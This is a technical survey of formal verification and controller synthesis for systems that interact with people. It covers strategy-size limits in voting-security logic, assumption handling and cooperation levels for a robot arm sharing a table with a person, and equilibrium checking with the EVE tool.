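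The sizes are a rough guide to human effort. The basic check had size 12 in the workshop version and 17 in the later one because the model of the voter had changed. Jamroga and colleagues concede that without a common reference model their numbers are "rather arbitrary". Size also doesn't reflect how often steps are repeated. In the workshop version, comparing a serial number of n symbols and a list of m preferences takes 9 + (2n + 1) + (2m + 1) steps. With ten symbols, that is 71 steps for 20 preferences and 111 for 40, but the size is the same because the rules are the same.

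### Being able to check and actually checking

A proof that the voter can verify her vote applies only to a voter who follows the strategy. The model also includes voters who don't. Jamroga and colleagues let them skip even the obligatory comparison of the receipt, and cite preliminary evidence that often few voters check. *NatSTV* (Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga, 2025), a presentation on a verification tool, lists other ways people affect security, such as making mistakes and ignoring instructions.

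Tampering with an election can be detected even if most voters don't check their votes. Suppose someone alters 100 votes and each affected voter independently has a 2% chance of checking. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If each has only a 0.2% chance of checking, it falls to about 18%. A simpler procedure can therefore make an election safer if it leads more people to check, though those who find a discrepancy must also report it and be believed. ATL can't express this benefit because it depends on how many voters check, and ATL only describes what they are able to do.

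### Limiting the voter and limiting the coercer

A limit on strategy size has opposite effects on claims about protection and claims about attacks. If a voter can protect herself with a strategy of size 17, she can also do so without a limit. The limit makes the positive result more believable because it excludes proofs that rely on superhuman strategies. It doesn't change the allowed set, since the coercer and everyone else outside the coalition can still do anything.

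The claim that attackers can't cause a harm φ is written ¬⟨⟨attackers⟩⟩^≤k φ. It means that no attack of size k or less works, though one of size k + 1 may. Limiting the attackers therefore weakens the guarantee, because it covers fewer attacks.

Two closely related properties of voting systems fall on different sides of this line. A system is receipt-free if voters can't prove to anyone how they voted. Jamroga and colleagues express this as

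¬⟨⟨coercer, voter⟩⟩^≤k F (end ∧ (K vote_i ∨ K ¬vote_i))

for every candidate i, where K means "the coercer knows that". So the coercer must be unable to find out whether she voted for i, even with her help. Coercion resistance is a stronger property. In the definition that *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) adopts, a coercer gives the voter instructions, and she must have a counter-strategy that achieves her own goal without the coercer being able to tell whether she obeyed. Requiring a short counter-strategy makes coercion resistance more meaningful for real voters. Considering only short attacks makes receipt-freeness easier to prove and less reassuring.

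In vVote, the receipt doesn't show whom the voter chose, but a coercer can still deprive her of a free vote by ordering her to mark the first row, whatever name is there, and then asking for the receipt. Obtaining the receipt takes a joint strategy of size 18. If no shorter strategy works, an analyst will conclude that the coercer can get the receipt when k is set at 18 but not when it is set at 17.

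Jamroga and colleagues accept that attack size matters little against a powerful adversary who makes no mistakes. They defend the measure for coercers who are "neither skilled hackers nor good reasoners", such as a family member. That is reasonable for comparing how easy two systems are to attack, but it is a weak basis for a guarantee, since a clever attacker can write instructions that a family member only has to follow.

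The measure also does not separate the voter from her attackers. Any limit that allows the 17-symbol verification strategy also allows the 15-symbol attack by the coercer and intruder. Size measures how complicated it is to decide what to do, but not how hard it is to do it. In the attack, the rule for infecting the voting computer has a one-symbol condition, as does the rule for handing over a document at the polling station.

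### Later models of limited agents

Later researchers have added other human limits. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (2025) introduces a logic in which actions use up a player's limited resources and conditions such as "the queue is long" can be true to a degree. Checking takes polynomial time if the limits on strategy size and resources are fixed, but becomes harder if they can vary. A model no longer has to treat infecting a computer and showing a document as equally demanding, although someone has to estimate the resources each requires. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) allows rules that choose actions at random.

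Software can now search for natural strategies that researchers would otherwise have to write by hand. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) presents one such program. The search soon becomes very large, since 20 possible conditions and ten actions give 200 possible rules and about 10²³ lists of ten rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies this search as the practical bottleneck. A program that stops early has not shown that no strategy exists. It may have missed a strategy that would protect a voter, or missed an attack, which could lead people to believe wrongly that the voter is safe.

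Whether limits on memory matter depends on the goal. In plain ATL with full information, players who remember nothing can achieve everything that players with perfect memory can. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds goals about long-run average reward, which the coalition must secure against every behaviour of the others. For these goals, players with finite memory can guarantee more than players with none. Perfect memory adds only slightly more, because finite memory is enough for any average strictly below the best that perfect memory can secure. The memory needed grows in proportion to the denominator of the target, so a target in hundredths may take about ten times as much as one in tenths.

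*Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) limits players to strategies that a computer could calculate within a given complexity class. For attackers, this resembles the usual assumption in cryptography that nobody can break a code by trying every key. This limit also shrinks the set of allowed strategies, but it is far easier to defend than a limit on a coercer's patience or intelligence, because it depends on how hard a calculation is for any computer. A coercer can't get around it by trying harder or asking a friend for help.

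## A robot arm sharing a table with a person: assumptions and cooperation in synthesis

The algorithm that checks an ATL formula also produces a strategy, as it did for the controller at the railway crossing. Reactive synthesis uses such strategies as controllers. An engineer writes a requirement, usually in LTL, and a program computes a controller that meets it however the environment behaves. If no such controller exists, the program reports that the requirement is unrealizable.

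*Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) describes a task that one person can make unrealizable. A robot arm has to build an arch from two supporting blocks and a third block on top. After each of the robot's actions, a person at the same table can leave the blocks alone or move one back to where it started. The requirement is F arch, meaning that the arch stands at some moment.

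The program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records how much of the task is done. It combines this with a model of the table to get a game in which robot and person take turns. Then, as in the railway example, it works backwards from the goal, collecting states from which the robot can force success. One such state has both supports standing, the last block in the gripper and the robot to move. But in the state just before it, the person moves and can take a support away, so the program leaves that state out and the calculation stops after a few steps. No controller exists for this task, whereas the robot in the cafeteria had a safe one that kept it still.

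### Assuming that she withdraws her hand

A designer can add the missing condition to the specification. If Ass is what the designer assumes about the person and Gua is what the robot must guarantee, the program looks for a controller that satisfies

Ass → Gua

on every run. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines an environment assumption as any non-empty set of environment strategies. When the environment is a person, this is the allowed set of human behaviours under another name.

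The implication has a well-known flaw. Suppose the person never moves the blocks but sometimes reaches into the workspace, and the arm can work only while her hand is away. The designer assumes that she always withdraws her hand: G (hand → F ¬hand). The implication fails only on a run where she always withdraws it and the arch never stands. A robot that grips her hand and never lets go makes the assumption false, and so meets its specification without building anything.

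*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured, and then injures one himself. In an LTL example from the same paper, a system must grant every request in the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, a second request is illegal, so requests can't keep coming. The two assumptions then can't both hold, and the system satisfies its specification.

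One safeguard is to accept an assumption only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the system does. The assumption about the hand fails this test in any model where the gripper can hold the hand. Bloem and colleagues describe another safeguard, built into GR(1), a widely used fragment of LTL. The system must respect its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out trapping the hand if "never close the gripper on a hand" is one of the guarantees. If the only guarantee is that the arch eventually stands, the system can still trap the hand, because no finite delay violates that guarantee.

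When the person breaks the assumption, Ass → Gua promises nothing. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that serves two kinds of request and assumes that they never arrive together. If they do so once, the system may ignore every later request and still be correct. At the table, a designer should therefore keep any requirement that protects the person out of the implication:

G ¬grips_hand ∧ (Ass → F arch).

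The robot then has to avoid gripping her hand against every human behaviour, and only the arch depends on the assumption.

### How little can the robot assume?

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) shows how to compute an assumption that makes an unrealizable requirement realizable while restricting the environment as little as possible. In an example from hardware design, a system must eventually grant every request, but may not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. This is impossible if the environment sends "cancel" all the time. It is enough to assume that "cancel" never comes, but a system built on that assumption can ignore the signal. It is also enough to assume that each request is eventually followed by a step without "cancel", which restricts the environment much less.

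There may be no single weakest assumption. One of their formulas can be applied to the shared table. Suppose the arm must either wait on the left until the person clears the left side, or stay off the left until she clears the right side. Assuming that she will eventually clear the left is enough, and so is assuming that she will eventually clear the right. Assuming only that she will clear one or the other is not enough, because the arm has to choose where to wait before she has shown which side she will clear.

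Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for small assumptions of a particular form, in two steps:

1. Find all states from which robot and person could still succeed by working together, and forbid the person's moves that lead out of this set. In the arch task, this would forbid dropping a block where neither of them can reach it. There is exactly one smallest set of forbidden moves that leaves the system's own options open, and the program finds it in polynomial time.
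2. Add fairness conditions on some of the person's remaining moves, like the one that made the railway controller eventually grant a request. Finding the smallest sufficient set of these conditions is NP-hard, so for large games it may take impractically long. Finding a set from which none can be dropped is easier.

For the arch, the fairness conditions would be that if the robot keeps putting the same block in place, the person sometimes leaves it there. Assuming only that she sometimes leaves the robot alone may not be enough, because each placement takes several robot actions. She could leave the arm alone whenever it reaches for a block and still undo every placement.

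The algorithm derives these conditions from the requirement alone, without any data about people. It shows designers what the robot needs from the person, but they still have to find out whether people behave that way. The assumption also adds computation to synthesis. Chatterjee and colleagues note that LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. According to *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, even deciding whether a formula is a legitimate assumption is equally hard.

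### Levels of cooperation

In their survey, Bloem and colleagues set four goals for a synthesized system. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as possible when they don't, keep trying when it can't force success, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. None of the methods they reviewed met all four.

One of those methods, assume-guarantee synthesis, computes programs for two components so that each meets its own specification when they run together. Each program must also work with any replacement for the other that meets the other's specification. Suppose a person offers parts to a robot, never two steps in a row, and the robot must take each part one step after she offers it. A robot that reaches out every third step can work with a person who offers a part every third step, but not with one who offers a part every second step. A robot that watches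 for each part works with both, and only this robot counts as a solution. The person may act in any way that meets her specification, but if she violates it, the robot is no longer guaranteed to meet its own.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) treats the system and its environment differently, because only the system is being designed. One of its examples is a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's. Its design assumes that the pilot steers in a well-behaved way, but the stabiliser's own forces could cause the pilot to break that assumption.

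To exclude such controllers, they use two kinds of condition. The first, written φ, requires every run of the controller to satisfy φ. The second, written G⟨E⟩φ, requires that at every moment of every run, the environment could still act so that the complete run satisfies φ. Applying these to Ass, Gua and their combinations gives seven basic conditions, which can be combined in 128 ways. Many of these combinations are equivalent, and 14 levels remain after leaving out the trivial one. In the table, Ass is the assumption that the person always withdraws her hand, and Gua is the guarantee that the arch eventually stands. The last column lists the levels directly below each one.

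| Level | Formula | What the controller ensures | Next down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gua ∧ Ass | the arch stands and she withdraws | 2, 7 |
| 2 | Gua ∧ G⟨E⟩Ass | the arch stands; she can always still withdraw | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Gua | the arch stands | 5 |
| 4 | (Ass → Gua) ∧ G⟨E⟩Ass | if she withdraws, the arch stands; she can always still withdraw | 5, 9 |
| 5 | (Ass → Gua) ∧ G⟨E⟩Gua | if she withdraws, the arch stands; it always remains possible | 6, 12 |
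| 6 | Ass → Gua | if she withdraws, the arch stands | 14 |
| 7 | Ass ∧ G⟨E⟩Gua | she withdraws; the arch always remains possible | 8, 9 |
| 8 | Ass | she withdraws | 13 |
| 9 | G⟨E⟩(Ass ∧ Gua) | both together always remain possible | 10 |
| 10 | G⟨E⟩Ass ∧ G⟨E⟩Gua | each always remains possible, perhaps not together | 11, 12 |
| 11 | G⟨E⟩Ass ∧ G⟨E⟩(Ass → Gua) | withdrawing always remains possible, and so does satisfying the implication | 13, 14 |
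| 12 | G⟨E⟩Gua | the arch always remains possible | 14 |
| 13 | G⟨E⟩Ass | she can always still withdraw | – |
| 14 | G⟨E⟩(Ass → Gua) | satisfying the implication always remains possible | – |

A robot that traps the person's hand and stops working reaches only level 6. If it leaves her hand free and builds whenever the hand is away, it reaches level 4. With a second building area beyond her reach, it can finish the arch whatever she does and still leave her hand free, so it reaches level 2. Levels 3 and 4 are incomparable, because a robot at level 3 always finishes the arch but might trap her hand.

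The program that finds the best achievable level treats a controller as a tree. Each path through the tree is a sequence of human actions, and each node holds the robot's response to the actions so far. For each level, the program builds an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that meet the level's conditions. To check G⟨E⟩φ, the automaton picks one human action at each node as the start of a good continuation, then checks that φ holds on every path that follows these picks from some point on. If the automaton accepts a tree, the level is achievable and that tree is a controller for it. The program tries the levels from highest to lowest, and the designer decides which of two incomparable levels to prefer.

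The finished controller can also move up to a stronger guarantee during operation. Suppose the robot has to ask the person to calibrate it once, and she might do it wrongly. Once she does it correctly, the robot never needs to ask again, so it may be able to guarantee more than it could at the start. Synthesizing the controller takes at most doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does, though Bloem and colleagues warn that the automata are larger in practice.

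If the person leaves her hand in the workspace permanently, a robot at one of the top three levels still finishes the arch. At level 4 it doesn't, but she can always fix this by withdrawing her hand. Ranking level 1 above level 2 is less convincing, because to reach level 1 the robot must make the assumption true itself, for example by pushing her hand out of the workspace. That may be acceptable between two pieces of software, but most people would prefer level 2. The condition G⟨E⟩Ass is also weak, since it holds even if she can free her hand only with one awkward movement.

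### Limiting how often she interferes

If the person can undo every step, another way to make the arch possible is to limit her interventions to some number k. Muvvala, Wells and colleagues criticise this method in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024). With k = 30, the robot acts after the 30th intervention as though there will never be another, although it should arguably expect more interventions from someone who has already made 30. If she interferes again, the proof no longer applies.

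They model the interaction as a stochastic game instead. The person chooses her moves strategically and the robot plans for the most harmful ones, while probabilities describe slips such as a failed grasp. They tried two ways of dividing the turns. With one human action per robot action, she can undo everything, so the robot can't guarantee that it will finish. In the other version, there is a 5% chance at every state that she stops interfering for good. On average she stops after about 20 turns, and the chance that she is still interfering is about 21% after 30 turns and about 1% after 90. She eventually stops with probability 1, so the robot can win if the number of turns has no fixed limit.

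The tests used a simple task of putting objects in their places. The researchers solved the games with an existing program, PRISM-games, after finding a way to load the models about a hundred times faster.

| Turn-taking | Objects | Locations | States | Time to compute the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action each | 3 | 7 | 8,480 | 0.5 s |
| One action each | 3 | 13 | 393,800 | 21 s |
| 5% chance of stopping | 3 | 13 | 401,720 | 75 s |
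| One action each | 5 | 9 | 2,304,288 | 678 s |

With five objects and ten locations, the computer ran out of memory. Real tables often hold more than that.

In a physical demonstration, a robot played tic-tac-toe against a person, using a model in which both sometimes put a marker in the wrong cell. When maximising its own chance of winning, the robot took the centre and then preferred cells with few empty neighbours, where it was less likely to misplace a marker. When minimising the person's chance of winning, it left empty cells around her best move so that she was more likely to miss. This strategy is legitimate in a game, but a robot that benefits from human mistakes would be poorly suited to working alongside a person.

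The 5% chance is more flexible than a fixed limit, but it has a milder form of the same fault. It stays at 5% even after 30 interventions, which are evidence that she doesn't intend to stop. If she never stops, the robot may never finish, and the calculated probability of success was wrong for her.

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) limits the person in a different way, by letting her take away only one object at a time while the robot mixes drinks. In one run, she took the object the robot was about to grasp. The robot inferred that the others would stay in place and fetched one of those. When she later took the last object it needed, the robot waited until she returned it. The drink is never finished if she keeps that object, and the robot's inference is false if she takes two objects at once.

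### Giving her a chance to help

All the controllers so far rely on the person's restraint. *Let's Collaborate* (Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian, 2022) keeps the guarantee against every human strategy and changes what the robot optimises. In its example, the robot can build the arch near the person or in an area she can't reach. Building out of reach always uses 5 units of energy. Building near her uses 1 unit if she leaves the blocks alone and 7 if she interferes.

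A robot that minimises its worst-case cost always builds out of the person's reach. Muvvala and colleagues instead minimise regret, which is the difference between the robot's actual cost and the lowest cost it could have achieved against the same human behaviour.

| | She interferes | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Build near her** | 7 − 5 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| **Build out of reach** | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

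The largest possible regret is 2 for building near her and 4 for building out of reach, so the robot starts near her. It can make this choice without estimating how likely she is to interfere, but the choice does depend on the costs. If interference raised the cost of building near her to 10 units instead of 7, the largest regret there would be 5, and the robot would build out of reach.

The robot must also stay within an energy budget whatever the person does. In an experiment with a real arm and a budget of 10 units, the robot began the arch near the person, who moved a support away. It then built the arch out of her reach, using 6 units in total. A robot planning for the worst case would have used 4. In a second task, the robot had to line up three blocks. The person first interfered and later helped, and the robot went back to her side of the table to finish.

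Here a hostile person can make the robot use more energy but can't prevent it from building the arch. The guarantee still depends on the area being out of her reach, so it fails if she walks round the table, though a designer can at least measure reach. The main practical drawback is the long computing time, which arises because the robot's choices depend on what the person has done before. Computing a strategy for the arch took 405 seconds and 6 GB of memory with a budget of 10, and 898 seconds and 22 GB with a budget of 18.

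### Trying without a guarantee

If there is no area out of reach, a robot can still do better than give up. Best-effort synthesis looks for a strategy that no other strategy dominates. For tasks with costs, Muvvala and colleagues define this as follows. Let Val(σ, τ) be the energy the robot spends with strategy σ against human strategy τ, counted as infinite if it never finishes. Then σ dominates σ′ if

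Val(σ, τ) ≤ Val(σ′, τ) for every τ, and Val(σ, τ) < Val(σ′, τ) for at least one τ.

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Giving up is not admissible in the arch task, because it has infinite cost whatever the person does, while trying succeeds if the person leaves the blocks alone and does no worse otherwise.

Muvvala and colleagues prove that an admissible strategy always exists in these games, without assuming that the person is rational or has any particular goal. In the arch task, the robot rebuilds after each intervention. Among the strategies that do as well as possible in the worst case, they also single out those that use the least energy if the person cooperates. With these, the robot puts a box on top, because moving a cylinder instead would take more energy. Ordinary best-effort synthesis ignores energy use and may choose either object.

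Admissible strategies can be too optimistic. A robot may pass up a route that succeeds whatever the other player does and take a shorter one that works only if the other player cooperates. Both choices are admissible because each does better than the alternative against some behavior by the other player. Muvvala and colleagues therefore define admissible winning strategies, which never move from a state where the robot can force success to one where it can't. In one of their grid examples, the robot can reach its goal within 5 steps if the other player lets it through, but needs a budget of 12 to guarantee arrival by going around. With the larger budget, an admissible winning strategy goes around.

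If the robot has no winning strategy, an admissible strategy does not guarantee that the robot will complete the task. A person who undoes every step can keep the robot rebuilding until its energy runs out.

A robot could also ask her to stop. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025), the robot adapts to what she is doing and gives her feedback only when adapting isn't enough to ensure progress. If the two are arranging blocks in a diagonal and she starts the other diagonal, the robot helps with hers. If she keeps removing the middle block, which both diagonals need, it asks her to stop. The method works for any LTL task and guarantees that the robot eventually completes it if she eventually follows the feedback. This is still an assumption about her, but it is more plausible than assuming she knows what the robot needs without being told. A cooking test, in which the two had to keep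 producing soup, simulated the person with a program that chose actions at random with set probabilities, so the results don't show how often real people would follow the feedback.

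## The EVE tool: checking what holds in equilibrium

A robot that asks a person to stop interfering still assumes something about what she will do, whereas rational verification starts from what she wants. Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2025), motivates this with a self-driving car whose first priority is not to cause anyone's death and whose second is to reach its destination. If all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the best plan is to leave the car locked in the garage. Brice therefore suggests treating other road users as players with their own objectives.

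He still accepts worst-case assumptions about users where a system can meet its requirements whatever they do. A hospital lift can and should eventually reach every floor it is called to, even if a child keeps pressing the button for the first floor. A car on a public road, however, can't rule out every death.

The garage example is a good reason to leave some human behaviour out of the allowed set, or to weaken the requirement as passive safety does. It is a weaker reason to leave out all irrational behaviour, because that excludes drivers who fall asleep as well as the conspirators, and sleeping drivers are a much more realistic danger.

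### Three questions about equilibria

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment), a tool for rational verification. EVE takes as input a game in which all players move simultaneously, as in alternating-time temporal logic, and an LTL goal for each player. A player prefers any run that satisfies her goal to any run that doesn't, and has no other preferences. A choice of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player who misses her goal could reach it by changing only her own strategy.

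Write NE(G) for the set of all Nash equilibria of a game G, and π(σ) for the run that the strategies σ produce. EVE answers three questions, the last two about an LTL property φ:

- Non-Emptiness: does G have a Nash equilibrium at all?
- E-Nash: does π(σ) satisfy φ for at least one σ in NE(G)?
- A-Nash: does π(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE(G)?

Only A-Nash can guarantee that a property φ holds in every equilibrium. EVE searches for an equilibrium that satisfies ¬φ and returns yes if there is none. It therefore also returns yes when the game has no equilibrium, so it makes sense to check Non-Emptiness first.

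Gutierrez and colleagues argue that ordinary model checking can be too strict for such systems, because it also counts runs that occur only if some player acts against her own goal. They offer rational verification as a complement to ordinary methods, and say it is legitimate to ask why correct behaviour should mean rational behaviour. They mainly have in mind software agents, whose goals are known because their users specified them.

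### A worker and a robot at an aisle

A small game with a human player illustrates the method. A worker and a robot arrive at a narrow warehouse aisle, and both want to get through. The worker decides first. If she stays back, the robot drives through and a door locks behind it, so she never gets through. If she steps in, the robot can brake and let her pass before following, or keep going and hit her, and then neither gets through.

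| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | worker | in aisle (step in), held back (stay back) |
| In aisle | robot | both through (brake), collision (keep going) |
| Held back, both through, collision | nobody | the same state forever |

The worker's goal is F worker_through and the robot's is F robot_through. EVE's method has five steps:

1. Translate each goal into an automaton that gives every state a number, chosen so that a run satisfies the goal exactly when the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. For the worker, "both through" gets 0 and every other state gets 1.
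2. Guess which players reach their goals. With n players there are 2ⁿ possible guesses, and EVE tries them one after another.
3. For each player who misses her goal under the guess, find her punishment region. This is the set of states from which all the others, acting together, can keep her from her goal whatever she does. Treating the others as a single opponent turns this into a two-player game with the numbers from step 1, called a parity game, which existing software can solve.
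4. Delete every state that lies outside the punishment region of one of these losing players. Also delete every combination of actions from which a losing player could leave her region by changing only her own action.
5. Search what remains for a run on which all the players guessed to succeed do so. For E-Nash, the run must also satisfy φ.

If the search finds a run, there is an equilibrium that produces it. In this equilibrium, everyone follows the run, and if a losing player deviates, all the others block her from reaching her goal for the rest of the game. She can't gain by deviating, because she can only reach states where the others can block her. Players who reach their goals have no reason to deviate.

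At the aisle, the worker's punishment region contains every state except "both through". It includes "in aisle", since the robot can keep going there. The robot's punishment region contains only "collision", because in every other state the robot has already succeeded or can ensure that it will.

| Guess: who succeeds | States left | Run found |
|---|---|---|
| Both | all five | meeting, in aisle, both through |
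| Robot only | all except both through | meeting, held back |
| Worker only | collision | none |
| Neither | collision | none |

The game therefore has two equilibrium runs. Neither contains a collision, so the answer to A-Nash for G ¬collision is yes. In one of them the worker stays back, so the answer to A-Nash for F worker_through is no and the answer to E-Nash for G ¬worker_through is yes.

In the second equilibrium, the robot's strategy is to keep going if the worker steps in, so she can't gain by stepping in. This equilibrium still passes the no-collision check, because EVE checks φ only on the run that the strategies produce, and on that run she stays back. If she stepped in by mistake, the robot would hit her, but the check doesn't cover that run.

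### Benchmarks

Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE on two protocols from distributed computing. In one, servers switch between answering clients and exchanging updates ("gossiping"), and each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often. EVE confirmed that in no equilibrium do all the servers gossip forever, and that in every equilibrium at least one of them keeps returning to its clients. In the other, computers vote on which of them may change a shared data item. The researchers chose both examples to measure speed, and neither involves people. The times below are in seconds, with a limit of two hours.

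| System | Players | States | Non-Emptiness | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 17 | 634 | 336 |
| Gossip | 7 | 128 | 203 | over limit | over limit |
| Voting | 8 | 9 | 167 | 486 | 747 |

The researchers compared EVE with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS. For the gossip protocol with six servers, PRALINE took 255 seconds to check whether an equilibrium exists, and MCMAS exceeded the limit. MCMAS was the fastest with only two or three servers. EVE's lead looks larger on E-Nash, where it took 3.5 seconds with four servers, compared with 548 for PRALINE and 3,258 for MCMAS. But neither of the other tools supports E-Nash directly, and rewriting the question as one about existence added two players to the game, so the existence times give a fairer comparison.

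A third test is closer to the shared spaces in this report. Two robots start at opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each wants to reach the other's corner. Both must move at every step, so a robot can wait only by moving back and forth between two cells. In one four-by-four layout, only one robot has a safe place to do this, and no equilibrium gets both robots to their goals without a crash. In another layout, both robots have a safe place to wait, and such an equilibrium exists. On seven-by-seven grids with randomly placed obstacles, EVE took an average of 18 seconds to find out whether an equilibrium exists and 49 seconds to look for one without a crash. The search for a crash-free equilibrium took 1.6 seconds on four-by-four grids and 23 seconds on five-by-five grids, mostly because each coordinate on the larger grid needs three binary digits instead of two, which makes the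 no-crash formula longer.

The tools sometimes gave different results. In a game with three players and five states, EVE found an equilibrium, while PRALINE and MCMAS found none. EVE lets a strategy depend on the actions the other players took, but the other two tools let it depend only on the states the game passed through. If two players could have caused the same change of state, a player must see the actions to know whom to punish. Whether an equilibrium exists can therefore depend on what the players can observe about each other.

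### How hard the problem is

With LTL goals, answering each of the three questions takes doubly exponential time in the length of the goals in the worst case, and no algorithm can avoid this. Most of this time comes from translating goals into automata. A goal of length ℓ can multiply the number of states by about 2 to the power 2^ℓ, which is 256 for a goal of length three and more than four billion for one of length five. The increase is usually much smaller for simple goals. On the seven-by-seven grids, the translation raised the average number of states from 228 to 909.

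Simpler goals make the problem easier. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, consider goals in GR(1), here restricted to formulas of the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then so do those". They also consider mean-payoff goals, where each state gives a player a number of points and she wants the highest long-run average,

lim inf (1/n)·(w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁) as n grows,

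where wₖ is her points in the state after k steps.

| Players' goals | Property φ | Difficulty of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME-complete) |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Mean-payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean-payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. Ordinary LTL model checking is also PSPACE-complete, so assuming equilibrium adds little theoretical difficulty for mean-payoff goals.

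A long-run average is a strange measure of what people want, though. Suppose the worker loses a million points once, in a collision, and then carries on as before. The loss vanishes when averaged over an unending run, so a rational player in this model would not mind being hit. To make the collision count, the modeller has to make the loss continue forever, for example by having the "collision" state at the aisle give her negative points at every step.

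Other ways of describing preferences cause more serious problems. In discounted-sum games, where later rewards count for less, nobody knows whether an algorithm for rational verification exists, because it would also settle a long-open problem. For games with chance moves, in which players may also randomise and want the highest expected payoff, Brice reports that it is undecidable whether there is an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range. Special cases may still be manageable.

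Brice shows that the problem becomes decidable, though still NP-complete, if every player is extremely averse to risk. A lottery that loses €100 with probability 0.99 and wins €10,000 with probability 0.01 has an expected value of €1, but an extreme pessimist treats it as a certain loss of €100. The problem is also decidable if every player is an extreme optimist, who would value the lottery at €10,000. Brice suggests the pessimist as a model for systems built to be completely secure, and the optimist for a hacker who can try as often as he likes, but most warehouse workers are neither.

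People usually see only part of a game's state. Gutierrez and colleagues note that with this limitation, whether an equilibrium exists is undecidable for games with LTL goals and more than two players.

### Checking one finished controller

A-Nash treats the system as another player that would switch strategies to reach its goal. But a robot on sale already has a strategy, which may not be a good one. Brice and colleagues study a version of rational verification in which the system's strategy is fixed and only the other players have to be in equilibrium with each other.

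The two versions can give different results. Suppose the manufacturer ships a robot that always keeps going. The worker then can't get through whether she steps in or stays back, so both are best responses. Stepping in leads to a collision, so the check on the finished robot fails. A-Nash gave a guarantee for the same game because it excludes this pair of strategies, which is not an equilibrium since the robot could have got through by braking, but that doesn't help the worker if the robot can't change its program.

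To carry out the check, Brice and colleagues build the controller into the game, so that each state also records the state of the controller's memory. The system then has no choices left. If the design leaves some decisions open, an extra player called Demon makes them. Demon's payoff is always zero, so any choice is rational, and the check covers every way of completing the design. The last step is to check that every equilibrium of the new game meets the requirement.

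This problem is coNP-complete in parity games and mean-payoff games, for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium. If a controller is unsafe, there is a counterexample that a computer can check quickly, but finding it may take exponential time. The problem is easier than EVE's partly because the goals in a parity game are already translated into numbered states. If every player wants to reach a target as soon as possible, as many pedestrians do, the problem remains coNP-complete for Nash equilibrium but becomes PSPACE-complete for subgame-perfect equilibrium.

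### Known goals and known strategies

The robot that always keeps going failed the check only because the worker's goal was yes-or-no. Being hit and staying back are equally bad for her under that goal, since she gets through in neither case. Adding her safety to the goal, as F worker_through ∧ G ¬collision, doesn't help. Staying back violates the first part and being hit violates the second, so both still count as failures.

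Points describe what she wants more realistically. Suppose she gets 1 point per step after getting through, 0 while held back and −9 after a collision. Against a robot that always keeps going, her only rational response is now to stay back, so there is no collision and the robot passes the check. The change in how her goals are described gets a previously rejected robot approved, although the robot is exactly as dangerous as before to anyone who steps in.

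The worker stays out of the aisle because of her goals and because she knows that this robot won't brake. A best response is defined against the strategies that the others actually use, so the proof assumes that everyone who meets the robot has learned its strategy. A worker with the same goals who is used to robots that brake will step in, even though her reasoning is sensible.

A robot that brakes whenever someone is in the aisle also passes, but it would pass whatever the worker wants or believes. For this robot, the worst-case proof is also the simpler one. The worker's rationality matters only for the requirement that she gets through. The robot can't force her to step in, but she can reach her goal only by stepping in. If she stays back anyway, she loses time but nobody gets hurt.

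### Punishing whoever deviates

In games with more players, the equilibria that EVE finds also require people to act together. As soon as a losing player deviates, everyone else has to notice, identify her and do their part in a joint plan to block her for the rest of the game, whatever their own goals. Each player has to keep track of the current state, the position in the planned run, and who has deviated, if anyone. With 64 states, a planned run of ten steps and four possibilities for who has deviated (one of three losing players, or nobody), each player has to tell apart 64 × 10 × 4 = 2,560 situations. By comparison, the voter in the previous example of human strategies needed a list of 11 rules.

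The plan also covers only one deviator at a time. If two people depart from the run at the same step, the strategies specify no particular response. They also specify none for a slip by someone who was going to reach her goal, because she had no reason to deviate. A Nash equilibrium doesn't need these responses, since it only has to withstand one player who deviates for her own gain, but people also slip by accident. Suppose 20 people each independently make a mistake with probability 1% at every step. The chance that two or more make mistakes at the same step is about 1.7%, and the chance that this happens at least once in 60 steps is about 64%.

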